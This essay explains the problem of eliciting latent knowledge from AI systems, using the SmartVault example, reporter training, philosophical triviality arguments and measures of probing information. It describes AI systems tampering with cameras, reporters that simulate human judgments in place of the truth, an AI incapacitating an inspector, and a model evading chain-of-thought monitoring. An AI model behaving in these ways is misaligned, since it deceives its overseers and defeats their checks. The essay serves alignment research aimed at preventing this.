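# Eliciting Latent Knowledge and the Complexity of Interpreting a Neural Network

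## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it knows, including facts its overseers can't check. The standard form of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation. Any solution needs a reader, something that turns the system's internal state into claims people understand. Much of the difficulty lies in how complicated that reader has to be. A very simple reader may miss what the system knows, while a very powerful one may work out the answers itself or find a structure in the system that isn't there.

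A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. When the network processes an input, each stage of the chain produces intermediate numbers, called activations. Training starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time, using a procedure called gradient descent, to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones its trainers wanted. Nobody decides in advance what the activations should mean, so researchers who want to find out often train a probe, a small model that takes the activations as input and predicts a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is true. Latent knowledge is information that a network uses in its computation but that may not appear in its output.

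### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem using the example of a diamond kept in a building called the SmartVault. The building has too many sensors and actuators for any human to work out how to run them all, so an AI system runs them. The core of that system is the predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate forecasts, a second model learns to copy their ratings, and a search procedure searches many action sequences for one whose forecast the second model rates highly.

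The arrangement is attractive because judging footage is far easier than following the actions, but relying on footage is also its weakness. Some action sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief take the diamond, then put a fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a recording of the undisturbed room. All of them end in footage that appears to show the diamond on its pedestal, so the search has no basis for preferring those that stop the thief. This can happen without a system that sets out to deceive anybody, as long as the search ranges widely and the ratings depend on footage alone.

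Yet the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Suppose a plan switches the camera over to a recording. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor has to get right what the camera will show once it stops showing the room, and that depends on the switch: had it failed, the footage would show an empty pedestal. A crude predictor that always forecast a diamond would be right about this one plan by luck. A predictor that is right across many plans, including the ones where the tampering goes wrong, needs something in its activations that tracks whether the tampering worked. (When such a thing deserves the name of knowledge is a harder matter.)

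An obvious remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps some that watch each other, or to use more attentive viewers. Christiano and colleagues approve of these precautions but don't rely on them. A plan sophisticated enough to fool one camera may fool twenty, and nobody can settle beforehand whether it will, because that depends on the particular systems involved. They also dislike that the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect himself from his own security system. Sending somebody to look inside is of limited help, because a human inspector is one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. Another option is to refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody can follow, but if such systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

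A language model's written output serves much the same role as the footage, and overseers have relied heavily on one part of it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and puts less incriminating material into it. Although the evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

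### A reporter, and how it might learn the wrong thing

The vault's evaluators need to know whether the diamond is in the room. If it isn't, they can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra part of the network, called an output head, that takes the predictor's internal states as input and answers questions in human language.

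The natural way to train a reporter is by example. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, one whose tricks any careful person can see through. People watch the footage and answer questions about it. Developers train the reporter to match those answers, then use it on plans that nobody can follow, hoping it will still answer correctly. This could work because the predictor has already figured out the situation, and putting the result into words may well be the easiest way to answer.

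To show how it could fail anyway, Christiano and colleagues assume a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a quantity, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what the voltage is on a wire. An arrow from node A to node B means that the probabilities for B depend on the value of A. Once you set the observed nodes to their observed values, the net determines the probability of each combination of values for the other nodes. Inference means computing those probabilities.

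The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the proposed actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later footage. The human evaluator also has a Bayes net, but its nodes are for diamonds, thieves and cameras, while the predictor's net might have a node for what is at each point in space. The evaluator sees the actions and both the earlier and later footage, infers everything else, and looks up the node the question is about.

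Suppose that under one plan, a thief slips a screen in front of the camera between frames and steals the diamond. The screen shows the room as it was before the theft. Someone then asks the reporter whether the diamond is in the room.

One possible reporter is the direct translator. It starts from everything the predictor has inferred, including that the points above the pedestal contain air and some points inside the thief's bag contain diamond. It then computes each human node as a function of the predictor's nodes. For the node "where is the diamond?", the function loops over the points in space, finds the ones that contain the diamond, and converts their coordinates into one of the human options: inside the vault, in a thief's bag, or out of the country. Here the function returns "in a thief's bag", so the reporter answers "no".

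Another possible reporter is the human simulator. It uses only the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage. It feeds these into a copy of the human's net and makes the inference a person would make. The footage shows a diamond, and a person who didn't know about the screen would conclude that the diamond is there, so the reporter answers "yes".

Let *z* be the full state the predictor has inferred, and *o(z)* the part of it that a human evaluator can see. Let *T* be the translation from the predictor's nodes to the human's nodes, and *H* the inference a human makes from what is visible. The direct translator looks up its answer in *T(z)*, while the human simulator looks up its answer in *H(o(z))*. Because the human simulator's answer depends only on *o(z)*, it must give the same answer for two situations that look alike. It answers "yes" both for a vault with the diamond safe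 and for a vault with a hacked camera and no diamond, a pair described in *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's later post on proposed solutions.

| Situation | What a careful viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | It is in the room | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
| Theft behind clumsy, visible tampering | It is gone | No | No |
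| Theft behind undetectable tampering | It is in the room | No | Yes |

Only the situations in the top three rows can enter the training data with correct labels, and the two reporters agree on those. The same holds beyond this example. People produce the labels by looking at footage and drawing conclusions, so each label is an answer looked up in *H(o(z))*. The human simulator therefore matches every label, and the direct translator matches every correct label. If people are always right, the two reporters have the same loss, so the loss does not steer gradient descent toward either one unless the trainers add a penalty that differs between them.

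The problem is worse if people sometimes make mistakes. A viewer who misses a theft labels the diamond as present. The human simulator reproduces this mistake and scores perfectly, while the direct translator is penalized for giving the true answer.

People disagree about how much these errors matter. Christiano and colleagues recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected them to make sufficiently powerful systems fail, because the best model of how the labels arise will always include the person who gave them. Christiano and colleagues set the errors aside. They think that careful work can make them rare, for instance by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. But their main reason is that even perfect labels would not solve the problem, because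 the two reporters would still do equally well on them.

They admit that even in this simple case, they have no precise account of what the translation *T* should do in general, or of why it should exist. Their intuition is that both nets track the same reality, so one could go from the predictor's nodes to the world and from the world to the human's nodes. This leaves three separate questions: whether a faithful translation exists for a given predictor, whether training would find it, and whether a researcher who had it could tell it from one that only appears faithful.

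### Builder and breaker

The argument so far is one round of what Christiano and colleagues describe as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the humans might reason that could make the strategy fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. The builder may still object that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter anyway. If the objection holds, the breaker must find another case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

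The next proposal in their report is to get labels from the person at the controls instead of a viewer. A human operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the other humans, and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a human could think of. The operator thinks of three, exploits one of them, and so knows for certain that tampering took place. A viewer who thought of three other flaws notices nothing, so a reporter that copies the viewer now gets training examples wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that runs the human's net more thoroughly than any human would and checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it still misses an attack that exploits some quirk of transistors absent from the human's net.

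The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later invited the public to submit proposals. It received 197 and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to those that overcame all the counterexamples it had listed by then. ARC sorted the main families of proposals by the counterexample each one runs into.

One plausible counterexample is enough to reject a strategy in this game, however unlikely it is. Christiano had defended this worst-case standard earlier in *My research methodology*, where he looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, whatever neural networks turn out to be like. He grants that this standard is much higher than usual. It also explains why a counterexample can use a predictor made of one big Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to use a mess of heuristics, correlations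 and deductions instead. But a network could reason like a Bayes net about part of the world, and it would be odd if a method that handled the mess failed on this tidier case.

The cases that Christiano and colleagues study may never arise. Real networks might represent diamonds and cameras much as people do, and a reporter that learned from easy questions might turn out to answer hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously. In their experience, people who are optimistic about AI safety in practice are betting either on it or on getting by with weaker systems until those systems can help with the problem. Their main reason for studying these cases anyway is that a method that works only because AI systems cannot outsmart people may fail soon after they can, with little warning and no time to develop another. They add that a researcher can test many strategies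 on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

That is a good reason to want a worst-case solution, but it doesn't show that one exists, and Christiano himself put the chance at perhaps 50%. We also have to study real networks to learn how often they resemble a counterexample devised on paper.

The breaker is restricted too, and a counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues call this restricted problem narrow elicitation. For example, if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs, the reporter should say that it was stolen. But ELK does not require the reporter to decide whether the diamond is still the same one after a thief has replaced its carbon atoms one by one over many years.

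People mostly care about causal history, meaning why things look the way they do. Suppose somebody replaces a chair with a carefully matched one. A reporter fails if it claims that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, since that is false on any philosophical view of what makes a chair the same chair. However, the reporter does not need to explain new science. If an event involves nothing that humans have concepts for, "chance" or "something beyond your understanding" is an acceptable answer.

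Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that such modest answers would be enough to make powerful AI safe. If people can find out whether they are really alive, healthy and free to think things over, they can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves. They discuss at length a kind of manipulation that this approach could miss. An advertisement chosen with superhuman skill might change somebody's values over five years even if the answer to every narrow question was satisfactory. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such manipulation in other ways, but do not claim to have worked out how.

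### Measuring an interpretation

In the example with points in space, the translation was a short loop over coordinates. In a real network, the translation might be as simple as reading off one activation, or so long that writing it down takes more space than writing down the predictor. In general, an interpretation is a map from a network's activations to claims or variables that humans understand. Calling one interpretation more complex than another can mean several things.

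The complexity of a map from a network's activations to answers may mean its description length, the number of bits it takes to write the map down, or its running time, the number of steps it takes to produce an answer. It may also refer to the family of functions the map comes from, such as single activations, weighted sums of activations (the linear maps), small networks, or whole language models. A map can easily be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. A table that lists an answer for every possible input is enormous to write down but takes almost no time to consult. A program that tries out every conceivable theft can be a few lines long and run for years. A weighted sum of a million activations belongs to a very restricted family but takes a million numbers to specify.

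An interpretation with too little complexity, on whichever measure, can miss information that the network has. If the predictor spreads the diamond's location over thousands of activations in a tangled way, a linear probe may fail to find it, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't have the information. An interpretation with too much complexity can supply the information itself instead of finding it in the network. A reporter with enough capacity can contain a full model of human inference, which is all that a human simulator needs, or it can work out the diamond's location from the footage on its own. Its accuracy is then poor evidence about what the predictor represents. Christiano and colleagues expect the worst trouble where matching human concepts to the predictor's internals takes more complexity than the predictor itself contains. They warn that a reporter can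 then easily "make up" the structure that the researchers were hoping to find, and the researchers need another basis for choosing among interpretations that all fit.

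## Why can an interpreter of unlimited complexity find any structure it likes?

Philosophers ran into the problem of made-up structure long before there were large neural networks to interpret, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. A natural answer is that someone can map the object's physical states to the states of the computation so that the object goes through the right steps in the right order. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that if nothing restricts the map, every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If he was right, that theory implies that a rock has a mind too. His argument is just as much a problem for interpreting a neural network, because an interpretation is the same kind of map, with activations in place of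 physical states.

### A rock that counts

Putnam's proof, in the appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, is about finite automata, which are abstract machines with a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next. The simplest kind runs without input. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes ABABABA.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the proof using a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's total physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. Let *s1* be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s2* the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s7*. Since no state repeats, these sets don't overlap. Define the rock as being in state *a* when its total state is in *s1*, *s3*, *s5* or *s7*,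 and in state *b* when it is in *s2*, *s4* or *s6*. The rock then goes through *abababa*, so if *a* stands for A and *b* for B, it has run an automaton that goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any automaton and any object whose total state never repeats.

It is easier to see where the computing happens in a smaller case. A two-bit counter goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11, which are zero to three in binary. We can call the rock's states at four successive minutes *r1* to *r4*.

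| Time | State of the rock | First table: counting up | Second table: counting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *r1* | 00 | 11 |
| 12:01 | *r2* | 01 | 10 |
| 12:02 | *r3* | 10 | 01 |
| 12:03 | *r4* | 11 | 00 |

The same sequence of rock states counts up under the first table and down under the second. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible sequences of four two-bit numbers, and each of them has a table. We therefore know that a suitable table exists before we look at the rock, and we learn nothing about the rock by finding one. Someone who wants to know what comes after 10 can look up *r4* and read "11", but only because whoever wrote the table had already counted. The rock supplies only four distinct states. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a list of consecutive integers would do as well.

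The table also has to grow with the run, so a million steps take a million rows. A real counter built from two switches needs only one line for a run of any length, because the left switch always gives the first bit and the right switch the second. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* draws the same contrast with a computer's processor. Engineers fix which voltages count as 0 and 1 before any program runs, and they don't change this to suit the program. But Putnam has to write the rock's table afterwards, using his knowledge of the computation he wants to find.

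Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion with a less technical argument. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. Searle took this to show that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass. Pigeons that peck in the right order could serve as a computer, because an observer only has to treat the pecks as 0s and 1s, but they could not serve as a carburettor, which has to produce a certain physical effect.

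Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation, requiring causal relations among the program's states, would probably mean that the wall doesn't run every program. He thought this didn't address his deeper worry that an observer still has to supply the interpretation. The concession matters more than the worry for interpreting a network, because overseers can accept supplying the vocabulary themselves as long as facts about the network can prove their interpretation wrong.

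### Getting the other cases right

Chalmers tightens the definition as Searle had in mind. If the automaton goes from state P to state Q, then any state of the object that stands for P must lead to one that stands for Q. This must hold however the object reaches the state that stands for P, and even if it never reaches that state in the actual run.

The rock fails this test because, if a cloud had passed over at 12:01, the rock would have entered a state with no row in the table. It also fails if the counter has a reset button that returns it to 00. The counter then has eight rules, one for each of the four numbers with the button pressed and one for each without. The rock's run covers only three of these rules, and nothing about the rock corresponds to the button.

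Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, does not accept that what a system would have done on other inputs matters. He defends a weaker result than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. He uses this to argue that no functional account can explain feelings and visual experiences. Whether or not that argument succeeds, a reading of a network that fits only a single run does not help the owner of the SmartVault, who needs answers about plans the vault has not carried out yet.

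However, Chalmers himself shows that an object can meet his stricter condition quite easily. For automata without input, the object needs only a clock and a dial. The clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and the dial is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a different sequence of physical states, so there are enough sequences to cover the automaton's run from every starting state. All the required transitions then hold, including those the object never makes.

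Automata with input are harder to match because different inputs have to lead to different states. But if the object keeps a record of every input it has received, we can work out which state the automaton would be in after each possible input history and write that into the table. If the object also has a dial and gives the right outputs, it counts as an implementation. Chalmers's example is a device that outputs zero whatever it receives. With an input record and a dial added, the device implements, by this definition, an automaton that laboriously tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive.

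A neural network may be like that device. If its activations still carry enough information to reconstruct the input, an unrestricted map can recover the input, run any algorithm on it, and label the activations with the algorithm's intermediate results. These labels will be right on every input, so the map can pass every check on new data and still describe an algorithm that the network never ran. A later theorem about causal tests gives a similar result for networks in general.

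Chalmers responds by requiring more internal structure. He replaces the automaton's single state with a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the object and change in the right way as the others change. Putnam's trick now requires storing a huge amount of information, because every region has to record the previous contents of all the others. With three components, the record triples at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Such objects are impossible in practice, but Chalmers admits that they still satisfy his definition and that he would like to exclude them. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't explain what that would mean.

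He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move values around in memory. But if he drops the requirement altogether, the components can be arbitrary functions of the object's whole state, and the extra structure no longer constrains anything. Anyone interpreting a neural network faces the same choice, since a concept may have no fixed location there either. Requiring a fixed location could mean missing the concept, but allowing any function of the whole state would let an interpreter find any structure in the network, as with the rock.

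### What decoding costs

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies to the triviality argument by asking how much computation it would take to use the map. His example is a waterfall. The laws of physics take each initial state of the water to a different final state. We can therefore choose labels for the states that make the waterfall "compute" any rearrangement of a list, including one that encodes good chess moves.

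To play chess with the waterfall, a player would have to turn the position on the board into an initial state of the water, let it fall, and turn the final state back into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any procedure for making these conversions would have to solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't use it and needs about as much time and memory. He has no proof, and a proof would need details of how water moves. But if he is right, then in a sense that doesn't depend on any observer, the waterfall has nothing to do with chess.

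Complexity theorists had already met this difficulty. To show that problem A is at least as hard as problem B, they write a program that solves B by calling a solver for A. This means little if the program could solve B without the solver. So when they compare problems that are all solvable in a reasonable time, they restrict the program, for example by giving it a tiny working memory. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to perform either one by itself. He adds that the encoding must also be reasonable, since factoring a number is trivial if it is already written as a product of its prime factors.

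We can therefore test an interpreter by removing the activations and measuring how well it still does, a comparison called a no-access baseline. Let *x* be the predictor's input, *h* its activations, and *F* the family of interpreters a researcher would use. Let *A(x, h)* be the best accuracy any interpreter in *F* achieves when it receives both, and *A(x)* the best accuracy from the input alone. The gain from access is *A(x, h) − A(x)*. If a reporter answers 90% of questions correctly with the activations and 88% without them, it is computing nearly all of its correct answers from the input itself. If its accuracy falls to 55% without them, the activations add a lot.

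The gain depends heavily on *F*. In a trained network with no randomness, the input *x* determines the activations *h*. An interpreter of unlimited complexity can therefore contain a copy of the predictor and compute *h* from *x*, so it gains nothing from access to *h*, regardless of how much the predictor has learned. A very weak interpreter may also gain nothing, because it can't decode the activations. The test is informative only for interpreters between these extremes, where the gain reflects how much of the necessary learning or computation the predictor has already done. In practice, researchers can't find the best member of a family, so for a fair comparison they have to train the interpreters with and without access equally hard.

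A large gain from access to the activations still does not show that the interpreter is translating them. The human simulator, which judges the predicted footage as a viewer would, gains a lot because without the activations it would have to forecast the footage itself. Yet a screen in front of the camera still fools it. Giving the baseline the predicted footage as well removes this gain, but the activations may contain other intermediate results that help an interpreter guess. A large gain also does not show that the predictor uses the information in its own forecast.

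A gain near zero can also mislead. If the test questions are easy to answer from the input, both interpreters will do well, even though one may be reading real knowledge. The most useful test questions are ones that the predictor can answer but the interpreter can't answer on its own. For ELK, people often can't label these questions. Experiments that use language models as interpreters rely on the same comparison between interpreters and have the same limits.

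### Many dictionaries for one network

So far the interpreter has matched the states of an algorithm to the states of an object. But reporters use sentences, which Putnam addressed in an earlier argument. An interpretation of a language assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate (an expression like "is on the pedestal"). Putnam proved that, unless every predicate applies to everything or to nothing, any interpretation has an alternative that makes exactly the same sentences true in every possible world.

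The proof works by shuffling the objects and then shuffling the predicates to match. Suppose *u* and *v* are patterns in the predictor's activations that represent the diamond and the camera. The intended dictionary assigns *u* to "the diamond" and *v* to "the camera", and it counts "is on the pedestal" as true of *u* but not of *v*. If we swap *u* and *v* throughout, "the diamond" stands for *v*, but "is on the pedestal" is now true of *v*, so "the diamond is on the pedestal" is still true. "The camera is on the pedestal" is still false. In general, if *π* is the shuffle, an object *n* belongs to a set *S* exactly when *π(n)* belongs to the shuffled set *π(S)*, so no sentence changes its truth value.

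In a passage that the philosopher van Fraassen quotes, Putnam uses an argument like this to conclude that an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could set, would be true of the world. Logic guarantees that the theory has a model with as many objects as the world has pieces, and pairing each object with a piece makes the theory true. According to Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, causality is just one more relation that Putnam's argument leaves open to reinterpretation, so we can't escape the argument by saying that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds caused people to use the word. Researchers who study a network have an advantage over Putnam's theorist because they can change an activation and see what the network does, but they still have to choose what to call the activation.

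A reporter that used a completely and consistently shuffled dictionary would answer every question just as the direct translator does, so it would not hide a theft. It would, however, mislead somebody trying to find and edit the diamond's representation. The dangerous dictionaries for ELK are those that agree with the intended one on the questions people have labelled but differ from it on others.

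A writer on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes these dictionaries the centre of the problem. On this account, gradient descent searches for a dictionary between English and the predictor's internals that makes the teacher's answers come out true. The writer calls the task of matching words to the things they are intended to refer to Blind Translation. It resembles reading Egyptian hieroglyphs before the Rosetta Stone was found. A translator between two human languages can learn about both from existing translations, but the predictor never signals that a translation is wrong. Even if training were guaranteed to produce an honest translator, one that only looks up words and never falsifies a result, training could still pick whichever dictionary best fits the teacher's answers.

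Many bad dictionaries fit the labelled answers by coincidence, and their number probably grows as the network gets bigger relative to the set of answers. More answers get rid of some, and a penalty on long dictionaries gets rid of others. Both help for a reason familiar from codebreaking. If the key to a cipher is as long as the message, choosing the right key can turn the text into any message of that length, just as choosing the right table can make the rock count in any order. If the key is much shorter than the message, two different keys are very unlikely to both produce sensible text. Similarly, a short dictionary that makes thousands of answers true probably reflects something real in the network.

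However, the translator may have learned to predict the teacher's answers. If the predictor contains a model of how people think, a translator can use that model to work out what the teacher would conclude. The writer's other example, called a Gödelizer, works even if the predictor doesn't model anyone. It first works out what the teacher would answer, then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's internals under which that answer is true. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language is true under some interpretation.

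In the theft with the screen, the teacher would say that the diamond is in the room. The predictor's state includes both the real diamond and the picture of one on the screen. A Gödelizer can let "the diamond" stand for whatever produces the diamond-shaped patch in the footage. That is the stone in a vault nobody has tampered with and the screen in this one, so "the diamond is in the room" is true in both cases. The procedure doesn't get longer as the teacher answers more questions, so collecting more answers won't eliminate it. The writer therefore considers it easy to make answers true under some interpretation, but ELK needs them to be true under the intended one.

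The writer admits that the Gödelizer looks contrived, since a reporter that has already worked out the teacher's answer could simply give it. The writer suggests that a network might learn to produce convenient interpretations without modelling the teacher separately, but leaves this as a question for research. A penalty on complexity ought to favour the plain human simulator over a Gödelizer, which has to build a dictionary as well as simulate. So the Gödelizer mainly undermines the hope that forcing a reporter to take the form of a dictionary will make it faithful. Requiring one fixed dictionary for all questions would help, for the same reason that it helps to fix a processor's voltages in advance, but the writer expects this to be hard to enforce.

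### Training on people who read networks

The post proposes changing the teacher. So far the teacher has watched the footage and ignored the network, and training a reporter on such answers does nothing to make it respect the network's structure. Experts in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations the parts of a network perform, would instead provide the training answers. Each question would be about a specified piece of the predictor, starting with small pieces and moving to larger ones, and the right answer would be whatever an expert concluded after applying every available tool to that piece.

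The experts could also follow the predictor through its training. The name "Neptune" refers to the planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and speakers have passed it on since. Similarly, if researchers know that a network is about to train on pictures of cats, they can watch for the part that begins to respond to cats and track it as the network changes. The reporter would receive earlier versions of each piece along with its own earlier interpretations of them.

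This does solve the problem of the original human simulator. Two vaults that look the same on camera can now get different labels, because the expert looks at the activations, which differ. A reporter that judges only the footage will make errors in training, and so will a Gödelizer that serves the teacher who watches the footage.

But there is a new bad reporter, which predicts what an expert would conclude. It matches every label but copies the experts' systematic mistakes. In the post, the writer acknowledges this and hopes that following the network's history might reduce the mistakes, possibly to zero. In the game that Christiano and colleagues play, the breaker would describe a predictor that tracks tampering by a computation no expert can follow. The experts would misread the computation or find nothing, and the reporter would learn to do the same. The history helps only if the experts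 read the network correctly at an early stage and its concepts then change gradually enough to follow. The writer recognises that the concepts may instead change abruptly, as scientific theories sometimes do.

The experts also face Blind Translation, so the proposal assumes that someone can already recognise a faithful interpretation, at least for small pieces. This is still better than relying on footage, because researchers can build a small network to carry out a known algorithm and see whether the experts find it, whereas nobody can check a viewer's verdict on tampering that leaves no visible trace. It is unclear how far success on small pieces would carry over to a whole predictor, and the writer thought the field was a long way from being able to try the method.

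## When does a network know something?

The SmartVault's predictor has to track tampering somewhere in its activations, but people still have to decide when such tracking counts as knowledge. Christiano and colleagues accept a method as a solution only if the trained model never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer. They have no formal definition of "knows" and don't expect one until somebody solves the problem, so for now people have to judge case by case. They find this acceptable because every method they had considered fails in some case where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew. They would count it as significant progress if researchers got stuck arguing over whether an AI "really" knew something.

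*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists informal criteria for a convincing counterexample. Suppose the reporter gives answer A to a question about some fact *Z* in the world, but A′ is a better answer. The question must have one plain meaning, and the two answers must differ a lot. People must roughly understand how *Z* affects what they observe, and the AI must understand how people talk about *Z*. These conditions exclude disputes about words. For example, if the overseers believed that bad air caused flu, their idea of bad air would be too vague for an answer about it to be clearly wrong.

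The other criteria concern the computation. The best output has to depend on *Z*. Some feature of the computation has to correlate robustly with *Z*, and this correlation has to cause the AI's lower loss. On the particular input, the AI's output must also get a much lower loss than it would have if A had been the better answer, and this must be because of the same feature.

The causal condition excludes features that track *Z* by accident. Suppose thieves come only at night. An activation that tracks how dark the window is will then correlate with theft. It will also lower the loss, but because it helps the network predict the brightness of the footage, not because it correlates with theft.

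Now take the plan that switches the camera to a recording while a thief removes the diamond. Asked whether the camera is showing the room, the reporter answers yes. The predictor forecast a diamond because of a feature that tracks the switch, and the forecast would have been badly wrong if the switch had failed. This case meets all the criteria, so the reporter has failed.

It is less clear what the predictor knows about the diamond. Once the recording is playing, the footage looks the same wherever the diamond is, so the predictor's accuracy on this plan doesn't suffer if it stops tracking the diamond. It may track the diamond anyway, since in other plans the recording ends and the camera shows the room again, but its accuracy on this plan is not evidence that it does. A true answer about the camera is still enough for the evaluators to reject the plan.

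Christiano and colleagues don't offer these criteria as a definition. They accept that a case might meet all of them even though the model intuitively didn't know, and they don't know how to test for the criteria in an arbitrary network.

### Activations contain nothing new

One might hope to replace these judgements with a measurement. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all plans involve tampering, then before looking at anything we have one bit of uncertainty about whether a given plan does. Write *H(Z)* for the uncertainty about *Z*, and *H(Z | h)* for what remains, on average, once we know the activations *h*. The difference is the mutual information:

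*I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*

We can't measure how much a network knows about *Z* by how much information its activations carry about *Z*. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) showed why. The paper studied BERT, a language model that computes a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. Researchers had trained probes on these numbers to find out how much grammar BERT knows, such as whether it can tell that "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love".

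Their argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem according to which processing data can lose information but can't add any. A network without randomness computes its activations from its input *x* by some function *f*, so

*I(Z; x) ≥ I(Z; f(x))*

The activations therefore never carry more information about a property than the input does. If different inputs always produce different activations, they don't carry less either. In that case some function *f*⁻¹ recovers the input from the activations, and applying the theorem to this second step gives

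*I(Z; f(x)) ≥ I(Z; f⁻¹(f(x))) = I(Z; x)*

If different sentences always produce different activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the grammar of a sentence as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly (they ignore rounding).

This proof doesn't depend on training. A network with random weights has the same amount of information in its activations, as long as no two inputs produce the same activations. In the SmartVault, the earlier footage and the proposed actions likewise already contain all the information about tampering that the predictor's activations can contain. A decoder of unlimited power could extract it from the trained predictor, an untrained one, or the raw input. If we define knowledge as whatever such a decoder can extract, every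 network that preserves its input knows everything that follows from that input. Unrestricted maps caused the same problem with the rock.

Pimentel and colleagues accept the odd consequences. Any real probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so for the best estimate researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. But a perfect probe would tell them only about language, not the network. Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, a tool that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For parts of speech in Turkish, probes trained on BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while probes trained on fastText left only 0.23. Perfect probes couldn't do worse with BERT, because its activations determine the word and hence its fastText numbers. Pimentel and colleagues attributed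 the result to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, and urged researchers to find a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract.

### Information a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a measure. It starts with a family *V* of permitted decoders, for example all linear ones. A decoder *f* takes the activations and assigns a probability to each possible value of *Z*. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so it pays nothing for being certain and right, and one bit for giving the truth a probability of one half. The remaining uncertainty, *Hᵥ(Z | h)*, is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in *V* can achieve. *Hᵥ(Z | ∅)* is the same quantity for decoders that receive no activations. The usable information is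 the difference:

*Iᵥ(h → Z) = Hᵥ(Z | ∅) − Hᵥ(Z | h)*

Suppose again that half of all plans involve tampering, so that a decoder with no input has a loss of one bit. If the best linear decoder always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer when it reads the activations, its loss is about 0.15 bits, and the activations contain 0.85 bits of usable information. If the best linear decoder can't do better than guessing when it reads the raw footage and actions, the footage and actions contain no usable information. The predictor's computation has then made 0.85 bits available to a linear decoder without adding information in the ordinary sense.

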